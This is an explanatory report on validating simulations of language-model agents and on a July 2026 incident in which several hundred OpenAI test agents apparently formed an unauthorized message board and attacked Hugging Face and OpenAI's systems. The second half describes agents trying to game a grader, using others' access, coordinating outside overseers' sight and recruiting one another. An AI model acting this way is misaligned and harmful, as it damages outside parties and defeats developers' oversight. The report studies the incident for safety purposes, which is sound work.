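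Mi and colleagues tested the method on posts about real events from the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-4o mini classified real and simulated posts by features such as sentiment and stance, and the researchers measured the difference between the two distributions with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. When a small language model was given only a person's profile and the topic, the divergence was 0.97. Adding the summary and training the model further on Weibo data reduced the divergence by 47%, to 0.51.

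In a separate comparison, the summary reduced the divergence more than the training did. The divergence was 1.05 with neither, 0.75 with ordinary training alone, 0.62 with the summary alone and 0.48 with the full method.

The most striking forecast was about a rumor concerning the hurdler Liu Xiang. Given the real posts up to step 70, the method forecast a rumor level of 0.645, and the actual level was 0.643. But this is one number from one event, and forecasts that started earlier were less accurate. Mi and colleagues also simulated ways of stopping the rumor. In the simulations, a second intervention prevented a rebound, but they had no real interventions to compare this with.

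Larger language models did worse. Without the extra training, the divergence was 0.65 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.28 for one with 32 billion and 1.65 for GPT-4o mini. Mi and colleagues found that the larger models' agents gave very similar responses, so they represented a varied public badly. The method also needs someone to add outside events by hand, and small errors build up over long simulations.

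### From simulated agents to deployed ones

Most of these simulations use language models to imitate people, and the most common criticism is that the models are too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies. Of the 14 that compared their results with data on people, all checked averages, but only nine checked how much individuals varied, and most of those nine found less variation than among people. This criticism mostly doesn't apply when the population being studied consists of AI agents. If a developer deploys 10,000 copies of a model and simulates them with the same model, their similarity is part of what the simulation should reproduce.

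Sensitivity to prompts is a bigger problem for forecasts of AI agents. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompt told the agents to be strategic and maximize their payoff, in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. The cooperation rate of GPT-5.2 agents was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The format of the game history shown to agents made little difference.

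A developer therefore can't assume that a result will hold after a harmless-looking edit to the instructions, or that a check on one model applies to another. *Shachi* (2025) reports a similar problem with EconAgent, whose economy developed differently when other language models ran the households. Deployed agents receive different instructions from different customers, and companies replace the underlying models every few months.

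Ye and colleagues answer three objections to their demand for robustness tests. The first is that all scientific methods are sensitive to such choices. They reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this, and that simulations with language models need their own. The second is that such simulations should only suggest hypotheses. They answer that researchers already use the simulations to assess policies, and that results which survive many variations deserve more weight, though less than evidence from people. The third is that testing everything would take too many resources. They concede this and recommend testing the choices most likely to affect the particular claim.

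Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that many collective outcomes depend less on what agents say to one another than on what they can see, what they can do and what earns a reward. For example, a platform that slows the spread of false posts changes what users see, and a simulation in which agents only exchange messages can't represent that policy properly. Similarly, a simulation can't represent deployed agents properly if it leaves out their tools, spending limits or the order in which they act.

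Researchers also have little data to check whole simulated societies against. Li and Tao note that records of how a real population developed are rarely available, so researchers often judge a simulation by whether its conversations look realistic. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that the field has not dealt adequately with validation and that language models may make it harder. One reason, according to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), is that nobody can inspect the decision rules inside a language model the way they can hand-written ones. Meanwhile, the literature is growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that by the end of March, a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" returned 4,200 results for 2026 alone. In October, *The AI Evaluation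 Ecosystem* (2026) still described validation methods as "nascent".

Defenders think these problems are manageable. Wu and colleagues cite Jacy Reese Anthis and coauthors, who consider the method promising if researchers deal with bias and the lack of diversity. Wu and colleagues would use it to study broad patterns, such as whether a population splits into camps, but would not trust it for exact percentages or the path of any one agent. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 18 made no stronger claims than this.

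An AI developer is better placed than a social scientist, because it can simulate with the same model, instructions and tools that it will deploy, and compare the results with its own logs. Such a simulation is close to a trial of the real agents, limited mainly by cost and the realism of the surroundings. A surrogate fitted to the trial could extend it to larger populations, and the developer could refit it after every update. Fitting the surrogate would cost far more than Itkin's 67 cents if each decision came from an agent that works for hours. The surrogate would also cover only the actions the developer had thought to include. An agent with a browser and a code editor can take actions outside that list, unlike EconAgent's households, which only return two numbers.

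## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testing one agent and multiplying the result would not have predicted what the group did, even though OpenAI had launched the agents to work separately. The investigations that followed produced unusually detailed evidence about why.

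### From tens of thousands of agents to 700

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and it conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

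OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 came into contact through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and they posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| Agents in contact | About 1,200 | About 58% |
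| Agents on the board during the attack and for at least four hours before it | 533 | Over 90% |

The average for the whole population describes none of these groups well. The 1,200 were also not a random sample, because agents mostly looked for help when they were stuck. Some of them had probably stopped running before the attack began, so the 58% would understate how willing they were.

### Multiplying one isolated agent

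Suppose an analyst tests agents one at a time and finds that one in 500 discovers a way to attack an outside company. If 1,200 such agents work alone, two or three of them will attack. But if they share what they learn, one discovery is enough for all of them. The chance that at least one agent makes it is

1 − (499/500)^1,200 ≈ 91%

The likely outcomes are then no attackers or a great many, and two or three is among the least likely. A trial of 100 isolated agents would probably miss the danger, since it has an 82% chance of producing no attack.

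The one-in-500 rate is only an illustration, and the true rate for isolated agents may have been much lower. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If no single agent can do something, multiplying the single-agent rate by the number of agents gives zero, however many agents there are.

The forecast also assumes that the agents will stay isolated. A test of one agent can't check this, because that agent has no others to contact.

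### A flawed test and a shared mistake

The agents' difficulties had a common cause. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

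This flaw was a common shock that left many agents stuck at the same time, with the same reason to look for a way to cheat. An analyst would have seen little of this behavior by testing one agent on a solvable task, and would have learned more by giving it an impossible task and plenty of time.

The agents also shared a false belief. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, but thought the grader would check how they had obtained those answers and reject them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. If the agents had misjudged the grader independently, many would have submitted their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on a problem that did not exist. Similar models often choose the same wrong answer, and these agents were also passing their false belief on to one another.

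### Influence and unequal roles

An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Getting information about the grader or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, while 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and 21 cited helping the other agents. METR did not check these labels closely, and an agent's stated reasons may omit some of what influenced it. Still, at least some agents joined for reasons they could not have had if they were working alone.

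Some agents had far more influence than others. One issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, about 50 times as many as it would have if 500 agents had issued equal numbers. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

Since nearly all the agents ran the same model, these differences probably came mostly from their tasks, remaining budgets and time of arrival. They were also temporary. The leading agent's share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11 as others took over, and that agent was not a main coordinator of the attack. So an analyst could not have identified the future leaders by testing copies of the model, but might have predicted that leaders would emerge.

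A mean-field model suits the agents that followed, because they all read the same board. It could forecast how participation spreads once a method of attack exists. But finding such a method depends on a few individual agents, so Graber's model of the attack leaves out the discoverers.

### A tipping point or a shared disposition

On July 11, after one agent showed that an attack could work, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The jump is consistent with a tipping point, but it would also occur if all the agents were already disposed to cheat and lacked only a method, because each would then join once it learned of the method, however many others had joined.

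Agents can also copy one another without a tipping point. If every participant recruits others at a steady rate, even one will eventually draw in everyone.

The timing doesn't settle whether participants recruited other agents. If agents had a fixed chance per hour of joining once a method existed, the first hour would be the busiest. If participants recruited others, joining would be fastest when about half the agents had joined. The method appeared at about 4:40 a.m., and the busiest hour for joining began around 8:00. That delay fits recruitment, but agents also needed time to read about the method and see another agent reproduce it.

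Earlier events suggest that the agents were disposed at least to make contact and break rules. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that could not complete its task and used someone else's access to Hugging Face as early as May 13. In early July, OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board while repairing the system that hosted it. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had independently started at least two new boards. If contact had depended mainly on an unlikely first event, it would probably not have returned so quickly.

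The habit may have survived the reset in the research model's weights, because OpenAI had trained that model while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI found that unauthorized contact became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It believes the behavior began when models generalized from tasks where they were supposed to work together.

None of this shows whether agents would have attacked Hugging Face without seeing others do so. Agents on the board saw the method, other agents using it, and direct requests at nearly the same time. An experiment could separate these influences by giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment with a fake target. Researchers would vary whether the board describes a working method and, separately, how many other agents seem to be using it. If only the method affects how often agents attack the target, they share a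 disposition to attack when they know how.

If the number of participants also matters, the researchers could measure how an agent's chance of joining the attack rises with the share of agents already taking part, and look for a tipping point, as De Marzo and colleagues did with opinions. They could also run the whole population several times to see whether some runs never produce an attack.

METR could not have done this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The existing transcripts allow a weaker test. They show what many agents had read before joining, so researchers could compare agents that had seen only the method with those that had also seen many others using it.

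### Why activity fell

Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI classifier had picked out as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. METR attributes the drop to the loss of many ordinary participants at the same time and to the attack having produced little that helped with the grader, so the drop does not by itself show that the group depended on its leaders. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

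METR does not know why so many runs ended together, but suspects that some outside process stopped them. Because leaders and followers disappeared at once, the fall in total activity doesn't show how much the leaders mattered. If half of a population stops, total activity will halve even if nobody was following anyone. A better measure would compare the number of messages per remaining agent before and after the others stopped.

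Later events suggest that the leaders were replaceable. A new coordinator was active on July 13, and agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems until July 19. The board outlasted the agents that built it, and a later group found it and adopted some of its conventions. Stopping individual agents may therefore have little lasting effect if their messages remain and new copies keep arriving.

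### OpenAI's account and the limits of the evidence

OpenAI blames four behaviors for the attack: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from other agents. A developer can test for the first two with a single agent, but testing for the last two requires other agents, or at least messages that appear to come from them.

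OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader. In METR's sample of 100 agents, about 60% were mainly trying to learn about the grader, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Keeping solutions off the internet would therefore have removed only the less common motive.

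The OpenAI and METR investigations were not independent, since OpenAI supplied METR's data and METR's findings informed OpenAI's report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR found that this analysis was often unreliable. It believes the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

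OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. But OpenAI withheld some figures about the launch, so outsiders know only that the original population was in the "tens of thousands". The share of agents that joined the attack would be 3.5% if the population was 20,000 and 1% if it was 70,000.

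The incident is also weak evidence about commercial products. OpenAI points out that the agents ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and that it never intended to release the main model. A deployed population might behave better because of those safeguards, but it might also be much larger, run for longer and have more ways to make contact. One incident can show that a population of agents is capable of this behavior, but not how often it will happen.

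OpenAI could see that something was wrong without a theory of populations. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not have to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents' contact with one another was visible before the attack, but the people responsible for responding did not understand its significance.

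### Official guidance on interacting agents

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for AI safety research. It grew out of a meeting in May, before the attack. In the companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles. They warn that interactions between agents can cause failures even when no single agent is faulty or compromised. They therefore advise companies that deploy agents to test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

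This advice is mainly about systems in which agents are supposed to interact. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone, so a developer in its position could have decided that the advice didn't apply. Another recommendation, that developers test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, fits the incident better because OpenAI's agents shared all three.

Bengio and colleagues describe multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in the field and say that methods for evaluating groups of agents are only beginning to appear. Companies may also be reluctant to test their agents against a competitor's, because doing so could reveal commercial secrets. The companion report doesn't cover agents that work exactly as their developers built them but pursue the wrong goals, and the agents in this incident may have been of that kind.

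Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that some models recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. They cite the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and 29 governments back. Developers usually worry that such models will behave better in a test than in ordinary use. But OpenAI's agents knew that they were taking a test, and their efforts to pass it led them to attack Hugging Face. A test of many agents can therefore make a population look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in deployment, depending on what the agents believe the test rewards.
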